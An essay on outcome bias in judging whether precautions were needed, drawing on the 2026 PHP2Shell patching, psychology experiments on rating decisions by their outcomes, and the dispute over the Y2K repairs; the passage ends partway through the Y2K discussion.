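# Outcome bias in judging whether AI safety precautions were necessary

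## What the absence of a disaster can and cannot show

Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by its outcome, even when the outcome adds nothing about what the decision-maker could have known. Experimenters have looked for it mostly in judgments of surgeons and gamblers, but it applies equally to precautions, which take money or effort to make a future harm less likely or less severe. When the feared harm does not occur (a non-event), some people credit the precaution and others conclude that it was never needed. Companies that filter, test or hold back AI models now regularly face this argument, which is much older than AI and follows the same logic for a vaccine or a software patch.

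In October 2026, the PHP Foundation published fixes for two flaws that had been in PHP, the programming language behind some 70% of websites, for more than a decade. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over*, describes how researchers at the security group Calif used AI to help build working attacks on the flaws, which became known as PHP2Shell. Calif told the foundation, which maintains the language, and months of quiet work followed to get fixes to the largest web hosts before the public release on 21 October. Banks and airlines in Japan took services offline. A day later, Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*, reported that the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempted attacks, but officials in Germany, the Netherlands and Japan had not seen one succeed. By 30 October Whittaker,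 who had expected a wave of mass break-ins, reported that none had come.

The quiet had ended by 4 November, when Ferreira (2026), in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, described a new attack that chains flaws together and "ravages servers". Yet on 3 December Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, still asked whether October had been a real emergency or whether the security profession had overreacted.

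Irei's question combines three separate questions: whether the hazard was real, whether the precaution averted it, and whether the precaution was reasonable given what people knew at the time.

PHP2Shell was a real hazard, and the evidence for this does not depend on how the month ended. According to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*, Adel Karimi of the AI company Perplexity recorded 35 successful intrusions on decoy servers that Karimi had deliberately configured to favour the attacker. The security firm Trail of Bits had an unpublished attack that its chief executive said worked against ordinary configurations.

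Whether the early patching averted a disaster is much harder to settle. Whittaker says the secret head start for big hosts probably protected a lot of servers, but also that "we got lucky" because the flaws were hard to exploit. Both explanations may be true, and nobody has measured how much each contributed.

Thomas Caspers, vice-president of the German cyber agency BSI, said that the agency's planners had expected much faster attackers. They learned of the difficulty only afterwards, so it cannot show that their earlier plan was unreasonable. Denis Calderone, chief technology officer at Suzu Labs, likewise said on 26 October that the worst fears had not come true but the advice to patch at once still stood.

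Whether a hazard was real, whether the precaution against it worked, and whether taking that precaution was sensible are separate questions, and any combination of answers is possible. A precaution can fail to reduce a real hazard, and it can be a sensible choice even if the hazard turns out to be imaginary. Anyone who concludes from "nothing happened" that "they were wrong to act" is using one fact to answer all three questions.

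### The terms

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, explain when attention to outcomes becomes a bias. If a judge knows everything relevant that the decision-maker knew, and nothing more except the outcome, then any effect of the outcome on the judge's rating of the decision is outcome bias. Baron and Hershey quote the decision analyst Ward Edwards, who regarded a decision as a bet that should be evaluated by its stakes and odds.

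Hindsight bias is believing, once the outcome is known, that it had been more predictable than it was. It often occurs alongside outcome bias, but it changes a person's estimate of the odds. After a quiet October, for example, people may think anyone could have seen that the attacks would come to little. Outcome bias can occur without that change, since a person may accept that the chance of disaster was one in twenty and still think less of those who guarded against it.

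Baron and Hershey accept that paying attention to outcomes is sometimes reasonable. When the judge does not know what the decision-maker knew, a bad result is some evidence of a bad decision. Outcomes in a run of similar cases also give information about the odds. In their example, someone who draws a red card from a pack of unknown composition learns something about the pack, but someone who draws one from an ordinary shuffled pack learns nothing new. The absence of a disaster may therefore give information about the hazard that is useful for the next decision, without making the last decision any better or worse.

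Nobody directly observes what would have happened without the precaution (the counterfactual). This leads to the preparedness paradox, in which a successful precaution makes the danger look as if it had been small. The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose's "prevention paradox" is the different idea that a measure can do a population much good while offering little to each participant.

### What a non-event does to belief

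How much the absence of a disaster should lower one's belief in a hazard depends on whether people took precautions. Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone thinks a hazard is 50% likely to be real. A real hazard causes disaster with probability 90% if people do nothing and 10% if they take precautions. If the hazard is not real, there is no disaster either way. When no disaster occurs, the probability that the hazard is real should fall to about 9% if people did nothing, but only to about 47% if they took precautions.

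| | Nobody acts | People take precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard not real, no disaster | 50 | 50 |
| Hazard real, disaster | 45 | 5 |
| Hazard real, no disaster | 5 | 45 |
| Share of non-events in which the hazard was real | 5 of 55, about 9% | 45 of 95, about 47% |

This is Bayes' rule expressed as a head count. After a non-event without precautions, belief in the hazard should fall from 50% to about 9%. After a non-event with precautions, it should fall only to about 47%. The more effective the precaution, the less a non-event shows about whether the hazard was real. With a perfect precaution, belief would stay at exactly 50%, since no disaster would occur whether or not the hazard was real. With a weak precaution that only cut the chance of disaster from 90% to 70%, a non-event would lower belief to about 23%.

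So a non-event is strong evidence against a hazard only where the precaution was absent or weak.

The table also gives the chance that the precaution prevented a disaster when none occurred. Of the 50 real hazards, 45 would have ended in disaster without precautions and 5 still do with them, so the precautions averted 40, assuming that they never cause a disaster themselves. That is 40 of the 95 non-events, or about 42%. The absence of a disaster is therefore not enough evidence to conclude either that the precaution saved everyone or that it did nothing.

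Sensible people can draw different conclusions from the same non-event. Suppose two observers both start out 50% confident that a hazard is real. One believes that, if it is real, the precaution would cut the risk of disaster from 90% to 10%. The other thinks the precaution would leave the risk at 90%. After the non-event, the first observer's confidence that the hazard was real falls to 47% and the second's to 9%, and neither has made an error of reasoning. They now disagree about the hazard because they disagreed about the precaution, and the non-event cannot settle that disagreement because each interprets it according to their prior view. A comparison group would help, meaning people, countries or systems that faced the same hazard without the precaution. The long dispute over the Y2K computer repairs is largely about whether such a group exists.

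A period without disaster is strong evidence that a precaution was unnecessary only if the precaution was absent and the hazard had a fair chance to cause a disaster. If a real hazard would cause disaster in only 5% of years, one quiet year without precautions lowers the probability that the hazard is real from 50% to about 49%, and ten such years in a row lower it to about 37%. Conditions must also stay the same. Whittaker notes that researchers found several worrying PHP bugs in 2024, which went unfixed because they could not be exploited. The two uneventful years that followed were evidence only about the attackers of that period, and researchers with AI tools later made the exploits work.

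### "Not needed" and "a mistake"

Deciding whether to guard against a hazard is separate from deciding what to believe about it, and the arithmetic is simpler. Suppose a precaution costs 1 unit and cuts the chance of losing 100 units from 5% to 1%. Without the precaution, the average loss is 5. With it, the average loss is 1, and adding the cost of the precaution brings the total to 2, so it is clearly worth taking.

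Suppose 100 people face this choice and all take the precaution. For 95 of them, nothing would have happened anyway. The precaution averts the loss for four, and one suffers the loss regardless. Together they spend 100 and save 400. A critic who told each of the 99 who saw no disaster "you didn't need it" would be right about 96% of the time, because the precaution made no difference to 95 of them. But the critic would be wrong every time to add that the decision was a mistake, because a decision has to be judged by the odds and stakes when the person made it, not by what would have happened without the precaution.

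Katja Grace, a researcher who studies the future of AI, has made the same point about warnings, using the story of the boy who cried wolf. If losing the flock is a hundred times worse than turning out for nothing, then it is worth accepting up to ninety-nine false alarms to stop one real attack. (In the example above, the hundred people took 25 precautions per disaster averted, well inside that limit.) Grace points out that people rightly warn of very bad events while those events are still improbable. Most sound warnings will therefore not be followed by the event, and treating each unfulfilled warning as a disgrace will silence people who have the odds right. But Grace also wants alarmists held accountable, since anyone could excuse any number of failed warnings by saying the probability was small. The proposed solution is to collect the predictions that a person or movement has made and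 score the whole record.

This seems right, but the ratio of 100 to 1 applies to the shepherd. The neighbours who have to run up the hill may lose much less if the flock goes, so they may break even after ten alarms and have reason to ignore some that the shepherd has reason to raise.

The other limit is more troublesome because the defence depends entirely on the estimated odds. A critic might say that the true chance of disaster was 0.5% without the precaution and 0.1% with it. The precaution would then prevent an average loss of 0.4 but impose a loss of 1, so it was a mistake. The absence of a disaster is little help in choosing between the two estimates, because no disaster would follow the precaution 99 times in 100 under the defender's figures and 999 times in 1,000 under the critic's. The defender therefore needs to have had a reason for the 5% estimate that doesn't depend on what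 happened later, such as working attacks on test servers or a record of similar cases.

### When "it worked" excuses anything

The opposite error is to treat the absence of a disaster as proof that a precaution worked. If that absence never proves a precaution was unnecessary, defenders of any precaution, however wasteful, can claim it succeeded. Knowing about the preparedness paradox makes this mistake easier, if anything, because every sign that the danger was small can be mistaken for a sign of success.

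*Unfalsifiability of security claims* (Herley, 2016) argues that a successful attack can show a computer defence to be insufficient, but no observation can show one to be unnecessary. That would require knowing that no attack will ever come, and a prediction of attack with no date can never be proved wrong. Herley had used a six-character lowercase password at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident, but this does not refute the claim that a stronger password is necessary. New threats can therefore justify adding a measure, but no observation can justify removing one, so unnecessary measures inevitably accumulate unless the people who adopt them never make mistakes.

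Comparing protected and unprotected groups does not always settle whether a precaution helps, because its defender can have good reasons to discount a finding of no difference. The precaution may matter only in a rare event, as lifeboats make no difference to a voyage unless the ship sinks. Attackers may have found an easier way in that the precaution doesn't block. The study may also be too small, since detecting any benefit against an attack that hits one user in a million each year would take millions of users over several years. Each reason is sometimes correct, but if the defender can always use one of them, no observation could count against the claim that the precaution helps.

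Precautions that are never checked against outcomes can be a considerable burden. Herley could find no organisation that backed the usual password rules (make them long, change them often, never write them down) with evidence of better outcomes. The rules were also impossible to follow together, because using a different strong password for each of 100 accounts means memorising 4,525 random bits, which Herley compares to the first 1,362 places of pi. The rules may still have been useful, but nobody was getting any feedback on whether they worked.

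Herley's result concerns strict refutation, but evidence can still change a probability. Fifteen years without an incident cannot prove a weak password safe, but they should lower one's estimate of the danger, just as the years without precautions or a disaster did in the arithmetic above. This requires somebody to have committed to a probability of harm, or at least to a period in which they expected it.

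Herley similarly proposes that those who recommend a measure should state in advance the conditions under which it ought to make a visible difference. If those conditions arise and the protected fare no better than the unprotected, the claim is false. In the PHP2Shell case, a defender of the emergency patching might have predicted on 21 October that, once a reliable attack became public, unpatched servers would suffer many more break-ins than patched ones within a month. A count of compromised servers could contradict that prediction, unlike the statement that patching saved the internet, which a quiet October could not have contradicted.

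## Experiments on judging decisions by their outcomes

Since the 1980s, psychologists have tested whether people judge a decision by the odds and stakes at the time it was made. They have mostly found that the outcome affects people's judgments. Baron and Hershey ran the founding series of five experiments with 20 to 111 participants each, most of them students.

To isolate outcome bias, Baron and Hershey had to remove every sensible reason for considering the outcome. They sorted what people can know about a decision into actor information, which only the decision-maker has; judge information, which only the person judging has; and joint information, which both have. A patient's death can be evidence about actor information, such as a warning in medical notes that the judge has not seen. Baron and Hershey therefore gave the judge every fact the decision-maker had.

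They also stated the probabilities, so that hindsight bias could not account for a lower rating.

### One operation, two endings

In Baron and Hershey's best-known scenario, a 55-year-old man with a heart condition has stopped working because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of people who have the operation die from it. His physician decides to go ahead. In one version the operation succeeds, and in the other the man dies. The researchers chose 8% after a pilot study because it made the decision look difficult.

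Participants were instructed to rate the quality of the thinking behind the decision, from 3 (clearly correct, and the opposite would be inexcusable) through 0 (the decision and its opposite are equally good) to -3 (incorrect and inexcusable). In Experiment 1, 20 students gave the physician an average rating of 0.85 when the operation succeeded and -0.05 when the patient died. Over seven matched pairs of medical decisions, the average gap was 0.70.

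Each student rated both versions of every case, which appeared far apart in the questionnaire. Students gave both versions the same rating in 46% of the pairs, and many said they had remembered their earlier answer. When the ratings differed, students rated the successful version higher almost five times as often as they rated it lower.

Baron and Hershey then asked eight of the students whether they ought to take outcomes into account. Seven said no, though they had taken them into account, and one was unsure. Four of the eight said outcomes had not influenced them, but the ratings of all four showed the bias.

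*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the bypass scenario with 692 people recruited online, a much larger sample than the earlier 20. Each person read only one version, which is closer to ordinary life, where people see a decision turn out one way. The gap between ratings after good and bad outcomes was 1.10 standard deviations (the statistic d) when the physician decided and 0.77 when the patient did. Psychologists conventionally call 0.8 large.

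| Study | Who decided | Rating after success | Rating after death | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baron and Hershey | Physician | 0.85 | -0.05 | 0.90 |
| Baron and Hershey | Patient | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Aiyer and colleagues | Physician | 1.81 | 0.45 | 1.36 |
| Aiyer and colleagues | Patient | 1.76 | 0.90 | 0.86 |

Participants in the larger study gave physicians and patients almost the same credit for a success, but rated physicians much lower than patients after a death. Some participants objected on principle to a physician making the choice, which may explain part of the difference. The result still suggests that people who decide for others, as officials and companies do when they take precautions, have more to lose from a bad outcome than to gain from a good one.

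Aiyer and colleagues also asked whether outcomes should count. The average answer was above 4 on a scale where 5 meant "definitely yes", whereas seven in eight students had said no in 1988. Those students had just rated pairs of cases that differed only in how they ended, which may have made it obvious that the ending was irrelevant. Most people in the 2023 sample were apparently following their own standard when they judged by outcomes. Only 44 people said that outcomes should not count, and they still rated the decision higher after a success (d = 0.64, though with so few people the true figure could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.1).

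In *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) asked 2,058 Americans the bypass question and repeated it about four weeks later. The physician's average rating was 1.66 among people who read that the operation succeeded and 0.88 among those who read that the patient died. The second time, the averages were 1.64 and 1.04. But the success group read that 8% of patients die and the other group read that 2% do, so the result is not a clean measurement of outcome bias. With equal risks the gap would probably have been wider, because operating at a 2% risk is the better bet and it got the lower rating.

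The same team had a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, answer the questions as each participant would, using that person's other survey answers. The simulated participants approved of the operation whether or not the patient died. This does not necessarily mean that the model reasoned better, because its answers also showed more trust in medicine than people's did. In another question, only 4% of the simulated participants refused a risky vaccine, compared with about 45% of the real ones.

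### When outcomes are fair evidence

One objection is that people outside the laboratory seldom have all these facts, so judging by outcomes is a reasonable habit. Baron and Hershey largely accept this. They add that decision-makers may have a motive to mislead their judges about what they knew, which makes the outcome even more useful, and that people rarely set up commissions of inquiry into policies that turned out well.

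How much an outcome reveals depends on how rare the harm is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all surgeons are careful and operate only when the risk of death is 4%, while the other half are reckless and operate at 16%. If a patient dies, the chance that the surgeon was reckless rises from 50% to 80%. If the patient survives, it falls only to about 47%, because most patients of reckless surgeons survive too. A disaster is therefore a good reason to look hard at the decision that preceded it, but a single uneventful outcome supports very little. Most of the disasters people fear are much rarer than the deaths in this example. When nothing bad happens after a precaution, that is almost no evidence about whether the people who took it had good reasons, so a critic has to examine the reasons themselves.

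The objection might also explain the experimental results. Participants who were told everything may not have believed that they had been, as Baron and Hershey concede, and may have suspected that a physician whose patient died had missed something. Experiment 4 gave participants less reason for this suspicion. It told 29 of them that the physician knew nothing more than they did, that there was nothing more to discover, and that other hospital staff performed the operation. They still rated decisions an average of 2.90 points higher after good outcomes, on a scale from -30 to 30. They also predicted that physicians whose decisions had turned out well would be more competent in future, by 3.41 points on a scale of 100. Baron and Hershey had already excluded the ratings of anyone who thought that outcomes should count.

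Experiment 3 used gambles for money instead of medical decisions, and a fair roulette wheel settled each one, so nobody could have had inside knowledge. The gap was larger, at 9.91 points on the same scale from -30 to 30.

In Experiment 5, judging by the outcome led people to favour the worse decision. Participants imagined another student choosing between two decks of cards on behalf of both of them, with $20 each for a red card and nothing for a black one. One deck was an ordinary pack and the other had an unknown mixture. In some versions the student first drew from the unknown deck and then switched to the ordinary one. A red card suggests that the unknown deck has more red cards, so switching is a mistake after a red card and correct after a black one. Yet when the student won both times, having switched by mistake, 13 participants became more willing to let the student choose for them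 again and one became less willing. When the student lost both times, having switched correctly, three became more willing and 12 less.

Outcome bias is real, even though judging decisions by their outcomes is often useful. Baron and Hershey suspected that people learn the rule "bad outcome, bad decision" where it works and then apply it where it cannot work. Some participants in their studies treated luck as a personal trait, and one wrote that a good outcome "shows that the physician has good luck with his decisions".

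Another possible explanation is that a death draws attention to the arguments against operating. In Experiment 2, 41 participants rated the importance of each argument for and against a decision. When a physician had chosen surgery, participants rated the arguments in favour as more important after a success. Their ratings of the arguments did not shift in this way when the patient had chosen, or in a set of cases about medical tests. The outcome still affected how they rated those decisions, so attention can explain only part of the effect.

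### Why a successful precaution may get no credit

People often regard precautions as a waste of money when no harm follows. Within weeks of the PHP2Shell patches, people were already debating whether the security profession had overreacted. On this evidence, outcome bias should instead improve the reputation of such precautions, because the decisions to take them had good outcomes.

In Experiment 3, Baron and Hershey also told participants what the rejected option would have paid. In one case, a man chose a certain $200 over an 80% chance of $300. Participants rated this choice 15.1 when he learned that the gamble would have paid nothing, but only 9.3 when he learned that it would have paid $300, although he received $200 both times. Across four such pairs, the average difference was 5.03 points, about half the effect of the money actually won.

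Taking the certain $200 is like taking a precaution. A person who thinks a disaster would have happened without the precaution is like a participant who learns that the gamble would have lost, and a person who thinks nothing would have happened is like one who learns that it would have won. But the experimenter tells participants the result of the rejected gamble, while people judging a precaution have to imagine what would have happened without it, and they imagine different things. Two observers with the same bias could therefore both see that no disaster happened and reach opposite verdicts on the precaution.

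The gambles support this explanation only in part, because the ratings fell but stayed favorable. The score of 9.3 was still higher than the 7.5 that participants gave a man who took the same gamble and won. In all three sets of gambles that included a certain payment, they rated caution that proved needless above a gamble that won. If people judged precautions as these participants judged gambles, they would praise an unnecessary precaution less than a necessary one, but they would not mock it.

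In *Prospective Outcome Bias* (2020), Lewis and Simmons asked 403 people to imagine paying $10 for ten extra tickets in a raffle of 100 tickets with a $200 prize. In one version, they already held 60 tickets and won, but would have won without the extra ones. In the other, they already held 30 and lost. The extra tickets made no difference in either version, and participants knew this. On a scale from 1 (extremely bad) to 7 (extremely good), they rated the purchase 4.59 after a win and 3.18 after a loss. So people can mildly approve of an expense they know was unnecessary if things went well.

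Baron and Hershey's cases about medical tests come closest to a precaution against a threat that never appears. A woman has a 5% chance of a cancer that becomes more painful to treat the longer treatment is delayed. She and her physician agree to treat at once only if the chance is 20% or more. An X-ray detects 80% of cancers but gives a false alarm in 20% of healthy patients. Among 1,000 such women, 40 of the 50 with cancer would test positive, along with 190 of the 950 without it. A positive result would therefore raise the chance of cancer only to 40 in 230, about 17%, which is below the agreed threshold. Because the X-ray has a cost and a danger and no result would lead to treatment, the physician should not order it.

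Participants in Experiments 2 and 4 rated physicians who ordered the X-ray, which came back negative, and physicians who did not.

| Physician's decision | Experiment | Rating if the woman had cancer | Rating if she did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray | 2 | 11.2 | 16.8 |
| X-ray | 4 | 13.4 | 18.7 |
| No X-ray | 2 | -9.3 | -1.0 |
| No X-ray | 4 | -11.0 | -10.5 |

When there was no cancer, participants approved of a test that was not worth doing and disapproved of the physician who rightly skipped it. They had probably not calculated the 17% and thought that testing was simply what a careful physician does. Still, they favored the precaution rather than deriding it, even though the threat did not appear.

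The laboratory results therefore do not reproduce the contempt that people have shown for some real precautions, and at least three differences between the experiments and real cases might explain why.

One difference between these experiments and real precautions is that the experimenter always tells participants when things went well. They read that the woman has no cancer or that they have won the raffle. Outside the laboratory, when nothing happens, people may notice only what the precaution cost. If they do not count the absence of harm as a success, the precaution looks more like extra tickets for a raffle they lost.

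The experiments also cannot show how much of the gap in ratings comes from credit for good outcomes and how much from blame for bad ones. Aiyer and colleagues point out that neither their study nor the original had a group that rated the bypass decision without learning the outcome. If most of the gap comes from blame after a death, decision-makers would avoid criticism when nothing bad happens but would not earn praise.

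Finally, Baron and Hershey gave participants the probabilities to keep hindsight bias out, but nobody supplies them in a public argument. After a year without incident, a critic can come to believe that the danger had always been tiny, and a burdensome precaution against a tiny danger isn't worth taking. If so, much of the derision comes from hindsight bias, and the critics are reasoning correctly from lower odds of harm than the decision makers faced.

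A simple, direct test would have participants read about a precaution, its cost and the odds of harm, and then learn that no harm followed. Some would also learn that harm would have occurred without the precaution, some that it would not have, and some nothing further. A brief search found no such experiment. The closest it found were the X-ray cases, in which people rate a precaution after the threat fails to appear. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), a study of how people adjust their trust in automation, lists medical decisions, gambling, business decisions and football players' performance as areas where researchers have observed outcome bias. Lewis and Simmons's longer list includes military decisions and public safety, but the public-safety work is about hurricanes and near misses. No participants in the experiments described here rated a decision about AI, so applying the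 results to AI safeguards is an extrapolation.

### How expected outcomes affect the choice of precautions

Lewis and Simmons were mainly interested in what people do before the outcome. If people feel better about an expense when things go well, and can anticipate this, they should prefer to spend when things are already likely to go well. Lewis and Simmons call this prospective outcome bias. In their model, what people will pay for a better chance is a weighted average:

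willingness to pay = (1 − w) × (value of the improvement) + w × (expected value of the final chances)

Here w is the weight people give to the expected result, as opposed to the difference their money makes. Suppose w = 0.2 and the prize is $10. Raising the chance of winning from 80% to 90% adds $1 to the expected winnings and brings them to $9, so people would pay 0.8 × $1 + 0.2 × $9 = $2.60. Raising the chance from 10% to 20% also adds $1 but brings the expected winnings to only $2, so they would pay 0.8 × $1 + 0.2 × $2 = $1.20. Someone without this bias (w = 0) would pay $1 in either case.

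Experiments with real prizes supported the prediction. Participants could type "ab" repeatedly to raise their chance of winning. For instance, typing it 110 times raised the chance of a $5 gift card from 3% to 15%, or from 85% to 97%. The odds that they would agree to type were about 3.5 times higher when they were already likely to win. This preference was weaker but still present when they knew they would find out whether their typing had made a difference, so fear of discovering wasted effort cannot be the whole cause. In another study, people who expected the outcome not to affect how they felt about a decision showed no such preference.

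The pattern also appeared in imagined choices about avoiding harm, including whether to give a patient a painful treatment. The treatment cut the risk of death from 9% to 4% in the favourable version and from 96% to 91% in the unfavourable one. Either way, the treatment saves five patients in 100. Across the four scenarios of this kind, the odds that people would act were about 1.6 times higher in the favourable versions.

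If this holds for precautions generally, people will tend to choose the ones that are easiest to dismiss afterwards. Of 100 patients who take the treatment at the favourable odds, 96 survive, and 91 of those would have survived without it. At the unfavourable odds, nine survive, and four of those would have survived anyway. So 95% of the survivors in the first group didn't need the treatment, compared with 44% in the second, although it saves five lives in each. Lewis and Simmons did not study this consequence, but it follows from their figures. It may help explain why a precaution can be popular when people adopt it and look foolish later.

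### What reduces the bias

Knowing about outcome bias does not seem to be enough, since Baron and Hershey's students showed it while believing that outcomes were irrelevant.

Seeing both endings appears to reduce outcome bias. For the physician's bypass decision, the gap between ratings of the two versions was 0.90 among the students, who rated both, and 1.36 among the people in 2023 who saw only one. For the patient's decision, it was 0.25 against 0.86. The comparison is rough because the two samples differed. The 2023 participants also had to confirm whether the operation had succeeded just before rating the decision, which may have drawn their attention to the outcome. Some of the students were just repeating a rating they remembered, but remembering it may help, because a person who has called a decision reasonable when it ended well has to find a reason to call the same decision foolish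 when it ended badly.

A reviewer of a precaution could do the same by writing a second version of events in which people knew the same facts at the time but the disaster happened. For the PHP2Shell patching, the reviewer would compare the quiet October with an October of mass break-ins. If they would praise the patching in one version and mock it in the other, the difference in judgment comes from the outcome.

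Attention to the decision-maker's reasons can also help. Aiyer and colleagues describe a 2016 study by Sezer and colleagues that reduced outcome bias by making decision-makers' intentions more prominent before participants judged the decisions. For decisions that turned out badly, Baron and Hershey similarly recommend going back over the decision from the decision-maker's point of view at the time. Precautions need the same review when nothing bad follows, but they are less likely to get it because there is no disaster to prompt an inquiry.

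The surest remedy is to judge the decision before anyone knows the outcome. Aiyer and colleagues cite a 2010 experiment in which peer reviewers received one of two versions of an invented manuscript, identical except for the results. Reviewers were more likely to recommend publication when the results were positive. Some journals now avoid this problem with Registered Reports, in which reviewers assess a study's question and methods before the results exist. An organisation could similarly ask outsiders to rate a costly precaution on the day it adopts it, with the estimated odds and the cost on record, and keep the ratings for later disputes. People could then use the ratings to see whether the precaution had seemed reasonable before the outcome was known. To check whether it worked, the organisation could follow Herley's proposal and state in advance when the precaution ought to make a visible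 difference.

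## The Y2K computer problem and the dispute over its repair

Nobody kept such a record for the Y2K repairs. Governments and companies spent $200 billion on them, by the lowest common estimate, so that computers would keep working when 1999 became 2000. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and people have disagreed ever since about whether the repairs were the reason. Unlike most such disputes, this one has a rough comparison group, because some countries and many small firms did far less than others.

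### The fault

Many programs stored only the last two digits of a year. To find the age of somebody born in 1950, such a program subtracted 50 from 99 in 1999 and correctly got 49. In 2000 it would subtract 50 from 00 and get -50. The historian Loeb (2026), in *New Initials, Old Issues*, lists three things a computer might then do. It might carry on because the age did not matter to its task, accept and store the wrong number, spreading errors through a database, or stop. Loeb stresses that it was next to impossible to predict which would happen to a particular system.

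Programmers had a sensible reason for leaving the century out of dates. *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (Thomas, 2017) explains that storage was very expensive in the 1960s, when data was often stored on punched cards of 80 columns. Martyn Thomas, a software engineer, led the consultancy Deloitte's international Y2K work in the 1990s. American standards of 1968 and 1971 allowed six-digit dates, and in 1971 the programmer Robert Bemer warned that two-digit years called for extreme caution. But few programmers expected their work to last. Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, told Congress in 1998 that it had never occurred to him that the programs he wrote in the 1960s and 1970s would survive more than a few years.

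Computers had other date faults. The clocks on some personal computers went back to 1980 when the century changed. Some programmers had used the year 99 to mark the end of a file, and others had forgotten that 2000, unlike 1900, was a leap year.

Few organisations knew what systems they had, let alone which of them would fail. Thomas spoke to 60 IT directors from a single large British group and found that none was confident of being able to rebuild the key systems without introducing errors. Programmers had often changed the software without documenting it and then left. Machinery was harder still to assess, because it contained billions of small processors, or embedded chips, some of which kept the date. John Koskinen, the White House's Y2K coordinator, recalled in an interview that he had asked chip makers, power companies and telephone companies how big the problem was, and that none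 of them knew (Office of International Information Programs, *What Happened to Y2K?*, 2000).

The food company Kraft had to test 832 industrial controllers to learn that about 80 of them used dates and that about three of those would go wrong in 2000. Before the tests, any of the 832 might have been one of the three.

### The cost

According to Government Executive's *Agencies are 99.9 percent ready for year 2000* (1999), the Office of Management and Budget put the cost to the US federal government at $8.4 billion from 1996 to 2000. The Commerce Department estimated that American government and business together spent about $100 billion, while the consulting firm Gartner put the total at $150 billion to $225 billion. Koskinen considered $200 billion the most realistic worldwide figure, though a *Newsweek* journalist had estimated $500 billion.

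Thomas gives official British figures of £17 million in public spending on Action 2000, an agency that publicised the problem, and £70 million to help small and medium-sized firms with their systems. These figures exclude what government departments and companies spent on their own computers, and there seems to be no official total.

Even a correct total would overstate the cost of the precaution, because many organisations replaced systems they would have replaced within two or three years anyway. Koskinen thought federal agencies had done this in 20% to 25% of cases.

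### What testing found and what failed

Some organisations tested their systems by moving the clocks forward. In 1997, the car maker Chrysler set the clocks at an assembly plant to 31 December 1999. The security system shut down, so nobody could get in or out, and the staff time clocks stopped. A Swedish nuclear utility tried the same in 1998, and the reactor's computers failed to recognise the date and shut the reactor down. Britain's Ministry of Defence discovered that its Rapier anti-aircraft missile would not have fired. BP found a fault on its oil platforms and told its consultants that this discovery alone justified the whole programme.

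These examples come from Thomas, who had sold Y2K services and so had an interest in showing that customers needed them. But Chrysler's chairman described the plant test himself, and the ministry admitted the fault in the missile. The two examples are good evidence that the hazard was real, and they do not depend on what happened in January 2000.

The first widely noticed failure in Britain came a few days before 2000. Card terminals made by Racal checked dates four working days ahead, and they began rejecting valid cards when those dates reached 2000. Retailers claimed to have lost $5 million in sales.

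At midnight Greenwich time on New Year's Eve, a faulty Y2K repair left the Pentagon unable to process data from some of its intelligence satellites for two and a half hours, and for several days afterwards the Pentagon received very little data from five of them. Warning systems for dangerous winds failed at six American airports, and technicians restored the last of them in just over two hours. In Hong Kong, all 18 of the police instruments for testing drivers' breath stopped giving results, and it took up to ten days to fix them. A video shop in New York State billed a customer $91,250, the price of renting *The General's Daughter* for 100 years.

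The most harmful failure began in January 2000, when a computer system in nine British hospitals started miscalculating the ages of pregnant women, which doctors use to estimate the risk of Down's syndrome. More than 150 women received wrong results, and some at high risk were told they needed no further tests. Nobody discovered the error until a health visitor in Yorkshire noticed an unusually high number of babies with the condition.

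Some lists of Y2K failures are exaggerated. Thomas mentions 15 nuclear reactor shutdowns in Spain, Ukraine, Japan and the United States, but most of these were probably computer faults at plants that kept running. The UN-backed International Y2K Cooperation Center's *IY2KCC Summary Report on Y2K Glitches Experienced Worldwide* (2000) describes the two Spanish faults as non-critical and places a Japanese one in a plant's weather-monitoring system. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000) lists minor faults in non-safety systems at seven nuclear plants, and a 45% cut in output at a Ukrainian one.

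Other failures were never listed. Companies had no reason to publicise them, and the Senate committee found that 32 countries had reported no incidents to the official website, although reliable news services had reported many there. Both problems affect comparisons between countries.

### Two verdicts

The Senate committee concluded that the effort had been justified and the spending necessary. Its members wrote that testimony and research in 1998 and early 1999 had convinced them that the consequences of doing nothing were "too dire to justify a lesser effort". They based this judgment on what people knew at the time, but they were also judging their own work, having spent almost two years urging organisations to make the repairs.

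Koskinen claimed that if nobody had done any more work on the problem after early 1998, the New York Stock Exchange could not have opened on 3 January 2000, banks would have struggled to work out what they were owed, and payroll systems would have stopped. He also reported that Los Angeles County had checked thousands of its systems and estimated that about 60% would have failed.

Thomas agrees that the repairs prevented serious harm, but accepts that suppliers, consultants and headline writers exaggerated the threat. Some suppliers refused to certify equipment they knew had never contained a clock, so that they could sell replacements. Thomas adds that systems were less interdependent than people had feared, so failures seldom spread.

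Loeb calls Y2K "a challenge that was successfully met", but is more interested in what the search for faults revealed. At the first House of Representatives hearing on Y2K, in 1996, witnesses called it an infrastructure problem, because computers the public never saw helped run utilities, telephones and finance. Even people who did not use computers depended on them, and on choices programmers had made decades earlier to save money. Loeb applies this lesson to AI, which is now entering the same services, and it would hold whether or not the Y2K repairs were good value. Y2K also led many organisations to make their first full inventory of their computers. Before it, the US Defense Department had not known how many critical systems it had.

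*The Y2K scare* (Quiggin, 2005) makes the fullest case that the repairs were overdone. John Quiggin, an Australian economist, accepts that the work prevented some relatively minor problems but argues that most of the money spent specifically on Y2K was wasted. The official figure for Australia's share of that spending was A$12 billion. Quiggin thinks most organisations should have waited and repaired whatever broke, a policy known as "fix on failure". Hindsight bias cannot explain this view, because he had already argued for it in the Australian press in 1999.

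Quiggin points out that software errors were common and that organisations had learned to live with them. Engineers gave equipment that must not fail an independent backup or a safe state. For example, the gates at a level crossing drop when the power fails. Earlier leap years must also have produced many wrong dates, but nobody had thought them worth reporting.

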